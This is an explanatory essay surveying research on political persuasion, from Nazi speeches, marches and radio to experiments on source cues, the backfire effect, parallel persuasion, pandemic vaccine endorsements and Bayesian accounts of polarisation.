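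A comparison between places can also miss effects that were the same everywhere. If newspapers across Germany reported a speech in Berlin and it raised the Nazi vote by two points in every county, the vote would rise equally in visited and unvisited places, and the estimated effect would be zero. Selb and Munzert think this kind of spread was limited, because most of the press was hostile to Hitler, the Nazis' own national paper sold few copies, and German newspapers were mostly local. That is reasonable for the text of a particular speech, but less convincing for Hitler's general fame, which could have reached voters who never read his speeches.

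Like the American campaign experiments, the study measures only what one more event added, so it can't show how the party would have done under another leader. Hitler's speeches may have raised money or recruited the members who did the local campaigning, and Selb and Munzert say that their results leave this open. But the results are evidence against the idea that people who were close enough to hear him turned to him in large numbers.

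### Marches that won some streets and lost others

An average near zero can also hide movements in opposite directions. Counties averaged about 41,000 eligible voters, which is too large to show this well. Caprettini and colleagues had results from 622 polling stations in the city of Hamburg, most of which served fewer than 2,000 people.

On 17 and 20 April 1932, about 13,000 people marched through Hamburg for the Nazis, the second time by torchlight. The marches fell between the presidential runoff and the July election, and police files record their routes. Caprettini and colleagues compared how the Nazi vote changed at polling stations near the routes and at stations further away. If everyone at a polling station lived within 200 metres of a march, the Nazi vote there rose about one percentage point more than if nobody did. The average rise across the city was 5.6 points. The extra gain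 was still there in March 1933.

The marches raised the Nazi vote in neighbourhoods where more than about 29% of people already supported the party, and seem to have lowered it elsewhere. Among polling stations where the Nazis had between 35% and 40% in April, 77% of those on the marching routes had passed 40% by July, compared with 66% of the others. Among polling stations that started between 15% and 20%, only 38% of those on the routes had passed 20%, compared with 44% of the others. The areas in the first group had many shopkeepers and office workers, while about half the households in the second were working-class. Voters in the first group may have seen the marching columns as a sign of order and competence, and those in the second may have seen them as a threat.

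So the marches polarised opinion and probably caused some backlash. The evidence for backlash is weaker than the evidence for the average gain, because no single estimate for the hostile areas is decisive and the result is clear only in a joint test of all of them. Polling-station results also can't show which individuals changed their minds.

The marches also seem to have influenced people who never saw them. The researchers used death records from the 1918 influenza epidemic to estimate which neighbourhoods had close social ties, reasoning that places where deaths rose and fell together had a lot of contact with each other. Neighbourhoods with strong ties to the marching routes also moved towards the Nazis, and by November this indirect effect was about as important as the direct one. The measure gives more weight to ties with areas where the Nazis had gained, which might itself create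 part of the apparent effect, but a version without that weighting gave similar results.

Caprettini and colleagues' findings from Hamburg are closer to Selb and Munzert's than the contrast they draw implies. Both studies find that the Nazis gained roughly one percentage point near one of their events in the spring of 1932, which is far too little to explain the rise in their vote from 2.6% to 37.3%. The Hamburg study also suggests that comparisons between places understate the effect of propaganda, because people exposed to it talk to friends in the places used for comparison.

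### When the radio changed sides

Adena and colleagues counted only four broadcasts by Nazi politicians in the ten years before Hitler became chancellor, none of them by Hitler. Yet Goebbels said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio.

German radio carried almost no politics before 1929. That year the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against reparations for the First World War, and the government responded by broadcasting political programmes that supported it and democracy. After Hitler took office, he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the election of March 1933, and the opposition parties lost all access to it.

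Adena and colleagues used these two changes to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote. They calculated signal strength in each district from the transmitters' location and power and the terrain, then used it to predict how many households had a radio subscription. They then checked whether the Nazi vote changed differently in districts with more radio, after allowing for population, occupation, religion, earlier voting and distance from large cities.

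In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception had no clear relationship with the Nazi vote. In 1930, when the government's programmes were on the air, the party grew more slowly in districts with better reception. In March 1933, when the Nazis controlled radio, it grew faster in those districts. A fixed difference between districts, such as a dislike of the Nazis unrelated to radio, would not explain why the relationship reversed when the content changed.

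For 1930, each additional percentage point of households with a predicted subscription reduced the growth of the Nazi vote by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted rate of 18.76%. For 1933 the corresponding figures were a gain of 0.128 points and a rate of 22.83%. Multiplying them gives the estimated effect of radio on the national vote:

1930: −0.217 × 18.76 = −4.1 points

1933: +0.128 × 22.83 = +2.9 points

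Without radio, then, the Nazis would have won about 22.3% in 1930 instead of 18.2%, close behind the Social Democrats' 24.5%. In March 1933 they would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%. These figures assume that the pattern would still hold with no radio at all, although every district had some subscribers. Other versions of the calculation give larger effects.

The result for 1933 has two further problems. Nazi programmes replaced programmes that had opposed the Nazis, so the 2.9 points include whatever the party gained from silencing its opponents, and we can't tell how much came from Hitler's own talks. The terror of those weeks may also explain some of the apparent effect of radio, if the police and storm troopers were more active in districts with better reception. The controls for city size and region reduce this risk but don't remove it.

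Adena and colleagues also calculate persuasion rates, which leave out listeners who already agreed. If four voters listened to each subscribed radio, the rate was 36.8% for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazi campaign was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. Even so, the Nazis had a monopoly of the airwaves and the most famous speaker in Germany, and they converted only about one in ten of the listeners who did not already agree with them.

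Radio seems to have had more effect on the party's membership. Reception made no clear difference to recruitment in 1932, but the study attributes 58% of the people who joined in the first months of Nazi control to radio. By then, joining the ruling party was good for a person's career, and broadcasts that made the regime look permanent could have encouraged people to join without changing their beliefs.

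### Antisemitic propaganda and its audiences

After March 1933 Germany had no more competitive elections, so votes can no longer show what propaganda did. For the later 1930s, Adena and colleagues look at how people in different cities treated their Jewish neighbours. They use three outcomes:

- the number of Jews deported up to 1942, mostly after local people had denounced them;
- the number of antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938;
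- attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938.

On average, radio increased persecution. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between cities, deportations were 21% higher and letters 22% higher. Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues, perhaps because Nazi officials organised them and did not need to persuade the public.

The effect of radio varied sharply with how antisemitic a city had been long before the Nazis. To measure this earlier antisemitism, the researchers used data from Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* on whether a town attacked its Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In cities that had done so, the effect of radio on deportations and letters was between 2.6 and 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time and did not attack it, the propaganda appears to have backfired,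 as a stronger signal went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

Adena and colleagues conclude that at least some listeners changed their attitudes, in one direction or the other. If the propaganda had only assured antisemites that nobody would punish them, that could explain why it had little effect in some cities, but not why deportations and letters were lower where reception was better. The researchers suggest that people who knew the broadcasts were false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

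All of these outcomes are poor substitutes for an opinion poll. The average city sent fewer than two letters to *Der Stürmer* in four years, so a fall of 45% could mean that one person didn't write. A few informers could cause many deportations, and the number also depended on local officials and on how many Jews had already left. The figures therefore describe a small and unusually active part of each city. The study also compares cities with strong and weak signals at a single time, without the before-and-after comparison that makes the election results persuasive. Reassuringly, signal strength was unrelated to attacks on Jews in the 1920s, before the Nazis controlled the radio.

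The medieval measure is more controversial. Voigtländer and Voth found that towns with a pogrom in the fourteenth century also had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazis, so the measure seems to capture something lasting. But a medieval town's record depended on both what its people thought of Jews and whether its rulers protected them. Joseph Francis recently used AI language models to recode the historical sources and called the results fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026) argue in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* that none of their conclusions changes even if they accept his version of the data.

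The claim that propaganda worked best on people who already leaned towards it is supported by more than the record of Black Death pogroms. Adena and colleagues find the same pattern for deportations and letters when they use votes for a far-right party in 1924 in place of the pogroms, and radio also had a stronger effect where land ownership had been more unequal. The evidence for backlash is narrower. It comes mainly from the cities that had spared their Jews six centuries earlier, and the same reversal did not appear in places with a low far-right vote in 1924.

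## Why a speaker's name divides an audience when the same facts need not

Germans who listened to Nazi radio knew whose programmes they were hearing, so we can't tell from election returns whether they reacted to the arguments or to the people behind them. Experiments can separate the two. In most of them, a party leader's name pushes his supporters and opponents apart, while facts and arguments move both groups in the same direction by small and fairly similar amounts. If that is right, the divided ratings of famous leaders are a poor guide to how people would respond to the same arguments from a person or AI system they had not yet taken sides over. But some names attract or repel nearly everyone, and an argument that moves both parties the same way can still leave them further apart.

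### What a name adds

A source cue is information about who supports a position, as distinct from reasons for it. "The mayor wants a bus lane" is a cue, and "the bus lane would take ten minutes off the journey to work" is a reason. Coppock makes much the same distinction between group cues and persuasive information, and his claim that everyone is moved alike covers only persuasive information. Many political messages contain both. A famous politician can hardly make an argument without also giving a cue, since the audience knows who is speaking.

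Researchers measure the effect of a cue by describing a policy to everyone in the same words but telling only some people, chosen at random, who supports it. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, did this during the 2008 presidential election with policies on immigration and housing foreclosures. Barack Obama and John McCain took the same position on both, so he could truthfully attach either name. According to his summary for AJPS, the journal that published the study, McCain's name won no extra support from Republicans and Obama's won none from Democrats, but each name turned voters of the other party against the policy. In a further experiment, George W. Bush's endorsement turned Democrats against a policy without persuading Republicans. Party labels did not divide people in this way, so the division seems to come from particular politicians.

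An endorsement that repels the speaker's opponents and attracts nobody lowers total support. On these results, Obama and McCain would each have helped the two policies more by not endorsing them.

Donald Trump's supporters behaved differently. During his first campaign, Trump took both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, including abortion, guns and the minimum wage, so researchers could test whether his voters were following him or their own principles. Barber and Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, showed some people his liberal statements and others his conservative ones. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, a person in the liberal group might read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour, then say whether they did too. A control group answered the same questions with no mention of him. Strong Republicans, people who approved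 of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative. So were self-described conservatives, even when his position was liberal.

McCain could not sway his own voters with an endorsement, but Trump could. Republicans may have liked Trump more. Or they may have learned more from his endorsement, because his positions varied and few people could have guessed which one he would take.

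These experiments last a few minutes, but a dispute over the New Zealand flag suggests that cues can have the same effect over several years. John Key, the prime minister and leader of the centre-right National Party, campaigned to replace the flag, and the centre-left Labour Party opposed him. *If They Say “Yes,” We Say “No”* uses survey answers from about 6,800 people who were asked about a new flag in 2013, before anyone had proposed one, and again in 2016, at the height of the debate. National supporters were more likely to switch from opposing a new flag to supporting it, while Labour supporters were more likely to switch the other way.

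A flag is a good subject for such a study, because few facts bear on which design is better. But every New Zealander was exposed to the debate, so there is no control group. Each party also made arguments, and its supporters may have paid more attention to those than to the other side's, so some of the change could be a response to those arguments.

An endorsement can also change what people think of the endorser. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang (2023) told half of about 4,000 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design, in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Among Trump supporters, the news of the endorsement lowered trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short message. (A standard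 deviation measures how widely answers are spread.) Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11. The gap in trust between the two groups was 0.39 among people who read about the design and about three and a half times as wide among those who read about the endorsement.

Trump supporters who read about the journal's endorsement of Biden lost trust in the journal, and they also trusted American scientists in general a little less. Yet hardly anyone changed their opinion of Biden or Trump, even on the pandemic, which was the endorsement's main subject.

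### The backfire effect

Many psychologists and political scientists came to believe that unwelcome facts push people away, as an opponent's name can. In the 1950s Leon Festinger and two colleagues studied a cult whose doomsday had failed to arrive, and argued that a committed believer who meets undeniable evidence against his belief will often hold it more firmly than before. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported something similar in the laboratory. They gave the same two studies to students who supported the death penalty and students who opposed it. One study suggested that executions deter murder, and the other suggested that they don't. Both groups said afterwards that they were more convinced of their original view.

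The usual explanation was motivated reasoning. People want to be right, but they also want to reach a particular conclusion, and if they want it strongly enough they will find support for it in almost anything. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler extended the idea to false beliefs, reporting that a correction could sometimes strengthen the mistake it was meant to fix. This became known as the backfire effect.

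The 1979 experiment was a weak test of it. Every student read both studies, so the researchers had no comparison group that had read only one or neither. They also asked students how much their views had changed, which people may not know. A student who had just spent half an hour finding fault with a study might well say she felt surer of her position, even if she would have answered a plain question about the death penalty the same way as before.

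Guess and Coppock redesigned the experiment. They randomly assigned the evidence people saw, and measured attitudes directly as well as asking people how their views had changed. They ran two more experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage. In all three, people's views moved towards the evidence they had read, including those of people who had disagreed with it at the start.

The record on factual corrections is similar. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised subjects on which backfire should be most likely. They found no correction that backfired. Nyhan, who helped to discover the effect, now argues in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that later research and media coverage exaggerated the original finding, and that corrections usually make people's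 beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

Coppock thinks the belief that messages backfire lasted because researchers confused disliking a message with rejecting it. A Democrat may call a Republican's article on tax feeble and dishonest, yet still agree with its position slightly more than if she hadn't read it. Anyone judging by her reaction would probably miss the change.

Finding no backfire does not show that people weigh evidence fairly. Andrew Little, one of five political scientists who discuss Coppock's book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), is glad that his field no longer regards backlash as common. But he thinks motivated reasoning may often weaken the effect of an unwelcome argument without reversing it. Coppock did not measure people's motives, so his experiments can't rule this out.

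They are also consistent with the backlash that Nazi marches seem to have caused in parts of Hamburg. Anyone who watched a march knew who had organised it, and the marchers offered very little evidence.

### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock's theory of parallel persuasion holds that persuasion moves everyone in the same direction by about the same amount. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don’t argue, just talk data*, he gives the example of free school lunches. If people learn that the lunches reduce the number of pupils who drop out, supporters and opponents of the policy will both view it a little more favourably, but they will still disagree by about as much as before.

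The theory has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock accepts is false. A large enough experiment will sometimes detect a difference, say an effect of 3 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, though he regards these differences as too small to matter much in politics. In the weak form, information never causes backlash, where one group moves towards a view and another moves away from it. One clear counterexample would refute the weak form. Coppock found none in his own experiments, but he allows that backlash has probably happened somewhere and claims only that it is not the norm.

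One of his experiments used a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. The participants were ordinary Americans recruited online and policy professionals such as congressional staff and journalists. Coppock and two colleagues gave the article to some members of each group, then asked everyone to rate a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The table gives the average change the article caused.

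| Readers | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited online | +1.13 | +0.54 | 0.59 |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 | 0.23 |

Democrats moved towards a Republican senator's proposal in both groups, though the change among Democratic professionals is small enough to be due to chance. Among the online readers, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, although Coppock presents these results as clear evidence of parallel persuasion. The two parties had started a little over one point apart, so the article polarised these readers without any backlash, widening the gap by roughly half. This effect may have come partly from the cue, since the article identified Paul as a Republican.

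John Sides, another of the critics, points out that when one party moves two or three times as far as the other, it matters a great deal which party it is. The two come closer if the less favourable party moves further, and grow apart if the more favourable party does. Both outcomes satisfy Coppock's weak form.

### Ten experiments during the pandemic

In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of cues and information on a single subject. They ran ten experiments on 85,191 Americans between October 2020 and December 2022, working with health officials who wanted to know which messages would persuade people to get vaccinated or wear masks. They tested 41 messages of three kinds: endorsements by well-known people, guidance or rules from an authority, and information about the virus and the vaccines.

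In October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, researchers described a safe, free and effective one and asked people how likely they were to take it. About two thirds said it was likely. Telling people that President Trump had endorsed the vaccine reduced that share by 9.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points. Intentions fell much more among Democrats than they rose among strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the head of the government's infectious disease institute, raised intentions by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When people read that both men had endorsed the vaccine, Trump's name no longer lowered intentions, and the split between the parties disappeared.

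The table gives the main results. Each figure is the average change, in percentage points, in the share of people who gave the answer the message favoured.

| Date | People asked | Message | Average change | Clear party difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | All adults | Trump endorses a vaccine | −9.2 | Yes |
| October 2020 | All adults | Fauci endorses a vaccine | +5.5 | No |
| Spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Biden endorses the vaccine | −9.7 | No |
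| Spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Obama endorses the vaccine | −10.9 | No |
| June 2021 | All adults | Official advice that only the unvaccinated need masks | +6.0 | No |
| September 2021 | All adults | Official advice that everyone should wear masks | +1.5 | No |
| September 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Figures on how contagious the virus is | −1.0* | No |
| September 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | A doctor stresses how contagious the new variant is | +1.6* | No |
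| Late 2022 | Vaccinated adults with no booster | Warning of a winter surge, and the benefits of boosters | +8.3 | No |
| Late 2022 | Parents, about boosters for vaccinated children | The same | +16.2 | No |
| Late 2022 | Parents, about vaccinating unvaccinated children | The same | +5.7* | No |

*Small enough, given the number of people asked, to be due to chance.

In a further experiment, researchers asked unvaccinated people to imagine that a restaurant, concert, sports match or trip required proof of vaccination. The requirement made them slightly more willing to get vaccinated in every case except the concert, and it did not consistently divide the parties.

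At first sight, these results strongly support the distinction between cues and information. Only Trump's name clearly split the public along party lines. Official advice moved Republicans as much as Democrats, which is striking because Americans were bitterly divided on the subject.

But the mask experiments did not test information in the strict sense. Baxter-King and colleagues added only the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the possible answers, naming the government's public health agency without giving any reason for its advice. That is a source cue, and so was Fauci's endorsement. The audience was divided, then, by the name of a politician it already disagreed about. A name that both parties trusted could move them together, at least for a while. By spring 2021, after Trump had begun to attack Fauci, Fauci's endorsement no longer had a positive effect among people who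 were still unvaccinated, though they were a different group from the one in October and might never have listened to him.

The results for information are also weaker than the label "parallel" suggests. Baxter-King and colleagues count a message as parallel if it moves both parties equally or moves neither. Three of their five information experiments found no clear effect on anyone. In two of the five, the data are consistent with a difference of more than 10 points between the parties, larger than most of the effects in the table.

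Both clear successes were among people who had already accepted a vaccine, for themselves or their children, and were deciding about a booster. Among adults who had refused, the same kind of information had no measurable effect. The study tested the endorsements by Biden and Obama on unvaccinated adults and the information about boosters on vaccinated ones, so it doesn't show that information would have worked better than an endorsement on the same people. All ten experiments measured survey answers, and some of the 16% of parents who changed theirs probably never took their child for the injection.

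### Names that repel everyone

Party leaders don't always persuade their own side. In spring 2021, endorsements from Biden and Obama made unvaccinated people in both parties less likely to say they would get vaccinated, which surprised Baxter-King and colleagues. Most of these Democrats were not firmly opposed to vaccination, as 79% said they were likely to get vaccinated.

The most likely reason is that many loyal Democrats had already had the vaccine by then, so those who hadn't may have cared little for their party's leaders. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest this, and also that some people may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. The parties may have differed more than the table shows, because there was a clear party difference for three more endorsements when the researchers analysed the answers without weighting them to match the population.

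Something similar happened in Kazakhstan, where American party loyalties can't explain it. Karpa, Pisareva and colleagues surveyed 1,420 parents there in March 2025 about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (*Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*, 2026). Some parents read an endorsement from the president, some from the Grand Mufti (the country's highest Sunni Muslim authority), and some from the Chief Sanitary Doctor, who oversees public health. Among parents who read no endorsement, 76% said they planned to vaccinate their children or had already done so. Each endorsement lowered that figure by 6 or 7 percentage points.

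The chief doctor did no better than the politician or the cleric. Karpa and colleagues conclude that parents no longer considered who was an expert and were resisting authority in general, in a country where people have little trust in institutions and resent the pandemic's compulsory vaccinations. An earlier study had found that religious leaders' endorsements reduced reluctance to take the COVID-19 vaccine in Kazakhstan by 7.4 points. If both results are right, an endorsement from the same kind of figure can persuade people while they are undecided and put them off a few years later.

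Even here, the fall was 11 or 12 points among non-Muslims, while Muslims barely changed their answers, whichever endorsement they read. The subgroups were small, so the size of that difference is uncertain. The question also covered both plans to vaccinate and vaccinations that had already happened. Reading an endorsement can't change whether a child has already been vaccinated, so either the whole fall came from parents who had not yet vaccinated their children, or some parents became less willing to say that they had.

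In both countries, the people who turned away were responding to a name presented with hardly any reasons. Neither study gives an example of a good argument that backfired.

### The same speech without the speaker

Famous politicians usually come with arguments as well as names. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, found a way to study the two together and then pull them apart. They took one speech in favour of immigrants and one against them from both Obama and Trump, who had each given speeches that could supply the material. They then hired an actor to record the same words. More than 13,000 Democrats and Republicans took part in the weeks around the 2020 election. Some heard a president, some heard the actor, and a control group heard nothing. The effect of the speaker is what remains after subtracting the effect of the words:

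effect of the speaker = effect of the president's recording − effect of the actor's recording

Two speeches from each of two presidents, heard by listeners from two parties, make eight combinations. In seven of them, people who heard the president's own voice clearly moved in the direction of the speech, by between 2% and 8%. Those seven include at least three of the four in which people heard the other party's president. In nearly every case the words accounted for most of the change, though the speeches were emotional appeals with no supporting evidence.

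The president's identity added to the effect only when he told members of his own party the opposite of what the party believed. Republicans moved further when they heard Trump himself speak in favour of immigrants than when they heard the actor, and Democrats moved further when they heard Obama himself speak against immigrants. In these cases the speaker's identity accounted for 44% to 60% of the change. This fits Barber and Pope's finding that Republicans would follow Trump to a liberal position. It may also explain why McCain and Obama couldn't move their own voters in 2008, if those voters already expected what they heard.

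Surprising speeches like these brought the parties closer on immigration, because each leader pulled his own side towards the other. The same loyalty could drive them apart if a trusted leader took up a new, more extreme position.

The experiment also tested whether a president's voice is enough by itself to make people think along party lines. Some participants heard Obama or Trump give the light-hearted speech in which presidents pardon a turkey before Thanksgiving, and it had no effect on their views about immigration.

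The study may understate the importance of the speaker. Participants knew that the actor was reading a presidential speech, and in 2020 many could probably have guessed which president had spoken harshly about immigrants. If so, the actor's version also carried a cue, and subtracting its effect from that of Trump's version removed part of what the researchers wanted to measure. But Democrats who heard Trump himself mostly moved towards what he said. This is evidence against a strong aversion to him, which should have shown up in this group whether or not the actor's audience had guessed.

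A Republican's speech persuaded Democrats here, although a Republican's name repelled them in Nicholson's study. The most obvious difference is how much other information they had. Nicholson's participants had only a short description of a policy and a name. People who know almost nothing about a foreclosure plan may reasonably treat a disliked politician's support as a bad sign, but they need such signs less once someone has given them reasons.

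Other experiments support this. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, finds that people seldom know much about a policy, but that when they do, this knowledge affects their attitudes at least as much as their party leaders' position does. LSE (2019) describes a study in which Democrats supported either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which their party favoured. They followed the party less readily once they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. The party also had less influence on a policy whose ideological meaning was plain from the start.

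A leader's opposition does not seem to block an argument either. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found that persuasive messages worked about as well even when people knew that their own party's leader disagreed with the message. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data with several extra checks and got the same result.

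### When people choose what to hear

In these experiments, unlike in ordinary politics, the participants read or heard what the researchers gave them. Sides objects that survey experiments force people to consume information, and that outside them public opinion often does not move in parallel. He also points to evidence that the effects are smaller in natural settings. Eunji Kim, another critic, adds that most persuasive messages in today's media carry group cues, which Coppock leaves out of his theory. If the theory holds only for messages without such cues, it may apply to only a small part of politics.

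Zhang's study of *Nature* suggests that a name can keep people from seeking out information. Participants read about either the endorsement or the journal's new design, and could then ask for articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus and choose the source. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s articles, and the share was 14 points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Zhang later showed everyone a statement, under the journal's name, that nearly all climate scientists believe humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were not clearly less likely to believe it than those who had read about the design. The endorsement seems to have done more to stop people from seeking out the journal than to stop them from believing what they read in it.

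Hearing different arguments can divide a public even if everyone responds to each argument in the same way. Suppose two groups start with 60% and 40% support for a policy. Hearing the case for it raises a group's support by 4 points, and hearing the case against lowers it by 4. If the more favourable group hears only the case for and the other hears only the case against, they end at 64% and 36%, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 28. Coppock suspects that unequal exposure to arguments and group cues are the two main reasons Americans disagree as much as they do.

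The effects of information also fade. Coppock estimates a typical effect at about five percentage points immediately after someone reads an article or watches an advertisement. Ten days later, only a third to a half of it remains. In the one study where he followed people for longer, the effect shrank during the first ten days and then held steady until the thirtieth. A small change that lasts a month could still matter if people keep meeting new arguments. Information may have an advantage here, Little suggests, because a person who already knows where her party stands learns nothing from hearing it again, while a new argument may still move her.

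Diana Mutz questions whether parallel persuasion helps people agree, since two sides that always move by the same amount in the same direction never meet. That is a fair description, but a persuader may not need the two sides to agree. Someone who wants a law passed only needs enough support overall, and small gains in both parties add to it.

Sides thinks the best real examples are gay rights and the legalisation of marijuana, which both Democrats and Republicans have come to view much more favourably over the past few decades, though the parties still disagree. On many other issues in the polling he cites, the parties have moved apart. He also notes that fewer Republicans have lately called gay relationships morally acceptable, and he blames group cues for the decline.

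## Five explanations of why famous persuaders have many opponents

A politician's name can turn people against a policy, but only if they already dislike or distrust him. They may doubt his motives, belong to a rival group, object to what he wants or believe what his opponents say about him. Persuasion may also play little part in creating opponents, and people in the middle of a conflict may just be more likely to become famous. These explanations can all be true at once, and Donald Trump's critics could supply examples of each. But they predict different opponents, appearing at different times, so evidence can partly separate them.

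### Trust in the speaker

Two people may react differently to a speaker because they disagree about what his support means. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how. It is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose two voters, Ann and Ben, know nothing about a policy and give it a 0.5 probability of being good, or odds of 1 to 1. Then a politician endorses it. Ann thinks the politician is twice as likely to endorse a good policy as a bad one, a likelihood ratio of 2, so her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Ben thinks the politician is half as likely to endorse a good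 policy as a bad one, a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so his odds become 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33. Both have reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the politician.

If they had read a trial of the policy instead, and agreed that its result was 1.5 times as likely for a good policy as for a bad one, both would have moved from 0.5 to 0.6. If they had read it after the endorsement, Ann would have risen from 0.67 to 0.75 and Ben from 0.33 to 0.43. This is parallel persuasion, in which both people move in the same direction and stay about as far apart as before.

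Ordinary distrust would not make Ben move away. Coppock imagines climate sceptics who think there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. They also think scientists would almost certainly report warming either way, with a probability of 0.99 if climate change is real and 0.98 if it is not. After reading such a report, they should raise their belief from 1% to 1.01%. To move the other way, a listener must think the speaker's support is a sign that the policy is bad. People may well think this about the leader of a party whose goals they oppose, but they have less reason to think it about a stranger.

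*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when rational people can move apart after seeing the same evidence. If they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction, however much they disagreed beforehand. They can diverge when some third factor affects what the evidence means. For example, Alice and Bob glance at a chess game between Smith and Jones and see that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White and Bob thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

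Jern and colleagues use the same idea to explain the 1979 death penalty experiment without assuming anyone was irrational. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. She also believes that when experts are wrong, their bias makes a study's result no better than a coin toss. She then reads one study on each side. Contradictory results are more likely if the experts are wrong, and she thinks most experts probably don't believe in deterrence, so her own belief in it rises to about 88%. Bob starts with the opposite views, and his belief falls from 20% to about 12%. Nobody knows whether the students reasoned like this, and Guess and Coppock's improved version of the experiment found no such divergence.

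To test whether people can reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 417 people two contradictory medical test results and asked which class of disease a patient had. Background figures on how common each disease was made it rational for some participants to become surer of their first answer. When the researchers asked them which test was more likely to be right, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control group. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* and found a similar pattern, but average confidence was barely higher than in the control group. An ideal reasoner's confidence would have risen from 65% to 83%. In a second study, telling some participants that one of the answers would raise their taxes made no clear difference to how far people revised their beliefs. So people can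 diverge for rational reasons, but in these experiments they did so less than an ideal reasoner would have.

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) discuss a case closer to politics in *Change My View*. In September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford told a Senate hearing that Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her, and he denied it. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Freeborn and colleagues argue that people interpreted the same testimony differently because they had different background beliefs. But politicians and commentators also took sides that week, and the data had no comparison group that missed the hearing.

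In the simplest model, two people's disagreement about a claim equals the difference in their trust in the source, multiplied by how much the source's reliability changes the claim's probability. Suppose they both think a policy has an 80% chance of being good if its backer is reliable and a 30% chance if he is not. One thinks there is a 90% chance that he is reliable, and the other thinks there is a 40% chance. Their estimates of the chance that the policy is good will differ by 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points. If the backer halves the difference in trust, he halves the disagreement without offering a new argument for the policy.

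The trust explanation also predicts that a surprising endorsement will have more effect than one everyone expected, which should have little effect because it would have come whether the policy was good or bad. Afrouzi and colleagues found this pattern when Trump spoke in favour of immigrants and Obama spoke against them. Supporters who followed their leader only out of loyalty would have followed him just as readily when he said what they expected.

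Coppock points out that explanations of this kind are consistent with every possible response, including backlash, because Bayes' rule allows people to have any beliefs about how likely the evidence is. Researchers can therefore test the trust explanation only if they measure what people think of the speaker before showing them the message.

Dorst raises a different objection in *Rational Polarization*. In standard Bayesian models, a person's current opinion must equal her best estimate of the opinion she will rationally hold later. If a Democrat can foresee that four years of a Republican president will make her more hostile to his policies, she should already be more hostile. Dorst concludes that predictable polarisation can't be rational in these models, including Jern and colleagues', and he rejects some of their assumptions to argue that it can be. The objection matters here because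 reactions to famous politicians are often very easy to predict.

### Loyalty and filtering

People who follow politics closely tend to be the most divided, although they have heard more of the same facts than anyone else. The political scientist John Zaller offered an explanation in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A message has to pass two filters before it can change a person's mind:

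probability of change = probability of receiving the message × probability of accepting it once received

Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, quote Zaller's assumptions about how people receive and resist political messages. People who are more engaged with an issue receive more messages about it. People tend to resist messages that conflict with their values, but only if they know enough about politics to notice the conflict. An attentive opponent is therefore more likely both to hear a speech and to reject it.

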